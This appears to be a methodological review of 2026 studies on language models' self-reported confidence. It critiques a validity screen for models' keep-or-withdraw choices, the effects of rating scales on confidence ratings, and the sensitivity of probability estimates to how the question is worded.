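Clinical psychologists often check whether someone has answered a personality test meaningfully before they interpret the scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, applied this idea to 20 models. Each model answered questions from a set of 524, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. These choices are reports on single answers, but the method is meant for any self-report.

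Cacioli flagged a model as invalid if it did any of the following:

- kept at least 95% of its wrong answers
- withdrew at least half of its right answers
- withdrew at least half of its answers to questions on which nearly all models kept theirs
- withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones

Four of the 20 models failed. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right averaged –.20 among those four and .18 among the other 16. Cacioli reports this as a very large difference (*d* = 2.17, p = .001) and calls the comparison non-circular.

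It is circular in large part. The correlation between keeping an answer and being right always has the same sign as

P(keep | right) – P(keep | wrong)

and the last rule flags a model whenever this difference is negative. That rule caught three of the four models, so their correlations had to be negative. The fourth, Qwen 80B Think, failed because it kept 97.4% of its wrong answers. A model that does this can't have a high correlation either. If it was right 80% of the time and kept every right answer, the correlation would be about .14.

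The group's average also comes almost entirely from one model:

| Flagged model | Correlation between keeping and being right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | –.798 |
| Gemma 1B | –.031 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | –.001 |
| Qwen 80B Think | .047 |

The reported p-value assumes that correlations are equally spread out in both groups, but their standard deviations were .403 and .058. A version of the test without this assumption gives a p-value of about .16. Cacioli correctly found that the difference becomes clearer without DeepSeek-R1, since the other three all lie near zero. But removing models one at a time doesn't address the circularity.

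DeepSeek-R1 also does not fit the description of a model whose answers carry little information, because its correlation of –.80 is far stronger than the .18 of the valid group. Reversing its choices would give the best guide in the study to which answers were right and wrong. Perhaps the model or the software that read its replies confused the two options. The published counts give some reason to check, because they cover only 248 of the 524 questions for DeepSeek-R1. They also include no withdrawn answers for Claude Haiku 4.5, though the paper says elsewhere that Haiku withdrew about half of its wrong answers.

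The rules are also too strict and too lenient. Gemma 1B failed only because its difference was slightly below zero, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. In Cacioli's own simulation, a respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random passed, although random choices are useless for finding mistakes.

Screening is still sensible, since if a model keeps nearly all its answers, its choices are no use for deciding which ones to check. A fair test of these rules would classify each model on half of the questions and calculate its correlation on the other half, preferably with many more than four failures. It would also need to cover each type of question separately, because 12 of the 20 models had inconsistent results between judging finished answers and choosing beforehand whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline.

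### What the rating scale changes

Models use very little of a confidence scale from 0 to 100, so their ratings are coarser than the scale allows. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, the three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of ratings | Overall accuracy |
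|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 76% |

These favourite numbers are response habits. Gemini usually gave a higher number than GPT although it was less accurate, and only 79% of its answers were right when it gave 100. Within each model, the ratings still distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.88.

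Dai and Wang then tried other rating scales and added a seventh model. All seven models' ratings separated right from wrong answers somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's metacognitive efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. On a scale from 60 to 100, efficiency fell for every model, with GPT-5.2's dropping to 0.69. Models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range.

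Some of these effects may come from the analysis. Dai and Wang converted every rating to a position between 0 and 1, then counted it as high confidence if it passed a cut-off of 0.9 or, in a second version, 0.95. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the usual 0-to-100 scale, which passes the first cut-off, but 0.875 on a scale from 60 to 100, which doesn't. A model that gave the same numbers on both scales could therefore appear to have lost or gained insight. The advantage of the 0-to-20 scale might have a similar cause, because the scales differ in which of the numbers a model gives most often fall above the cut-off. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so comparing it across all the scales would be a better test.

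### What the wording changes

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the question about confidence. They took 99 trivia answers from each of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and asked for the probability that each answer was true. They then reworded the question, and finally asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%.

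The new wordings moved the estimates by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average. They moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, so a system that accepted answers above that level would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

Some of the change in Claude's estimates may be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers could not turn off the randomness in its replies, and they did not repeat the original question to measure that variation. DeepSeek ran on its least random setting, so the wording is a more likely cause of the change in its estimates.

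Asking a model how likely its answer is to be wrong, as well as how likely it is to be right, works like including a reversed item on a personality test. If the model gives a 90% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being wrong, the two add up to 110%. Assuming that a habit of stating high numbers raises both figures equally, it adds 5 points to each, and the corrected estimate is an 85% chance of being right.

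If a new wording changes estimates by an average of 8 points in either direction, every estimate may have risen by 8, which researchers can correct by subtraction. But half may have risen by 8 and half fallen by 8, which they can't correct this way and which makes the estimates a less reliable guide to individual answers. The AUROC also changed, from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek with the first rewording and from 0.959 to 0.927 for Claude, so the new wordings must have altered the order of some estimates. But DeepSeek gave only nine wrong answers and Claude eight, so a large change in the estimate for a single wrong answer could account for either difference.
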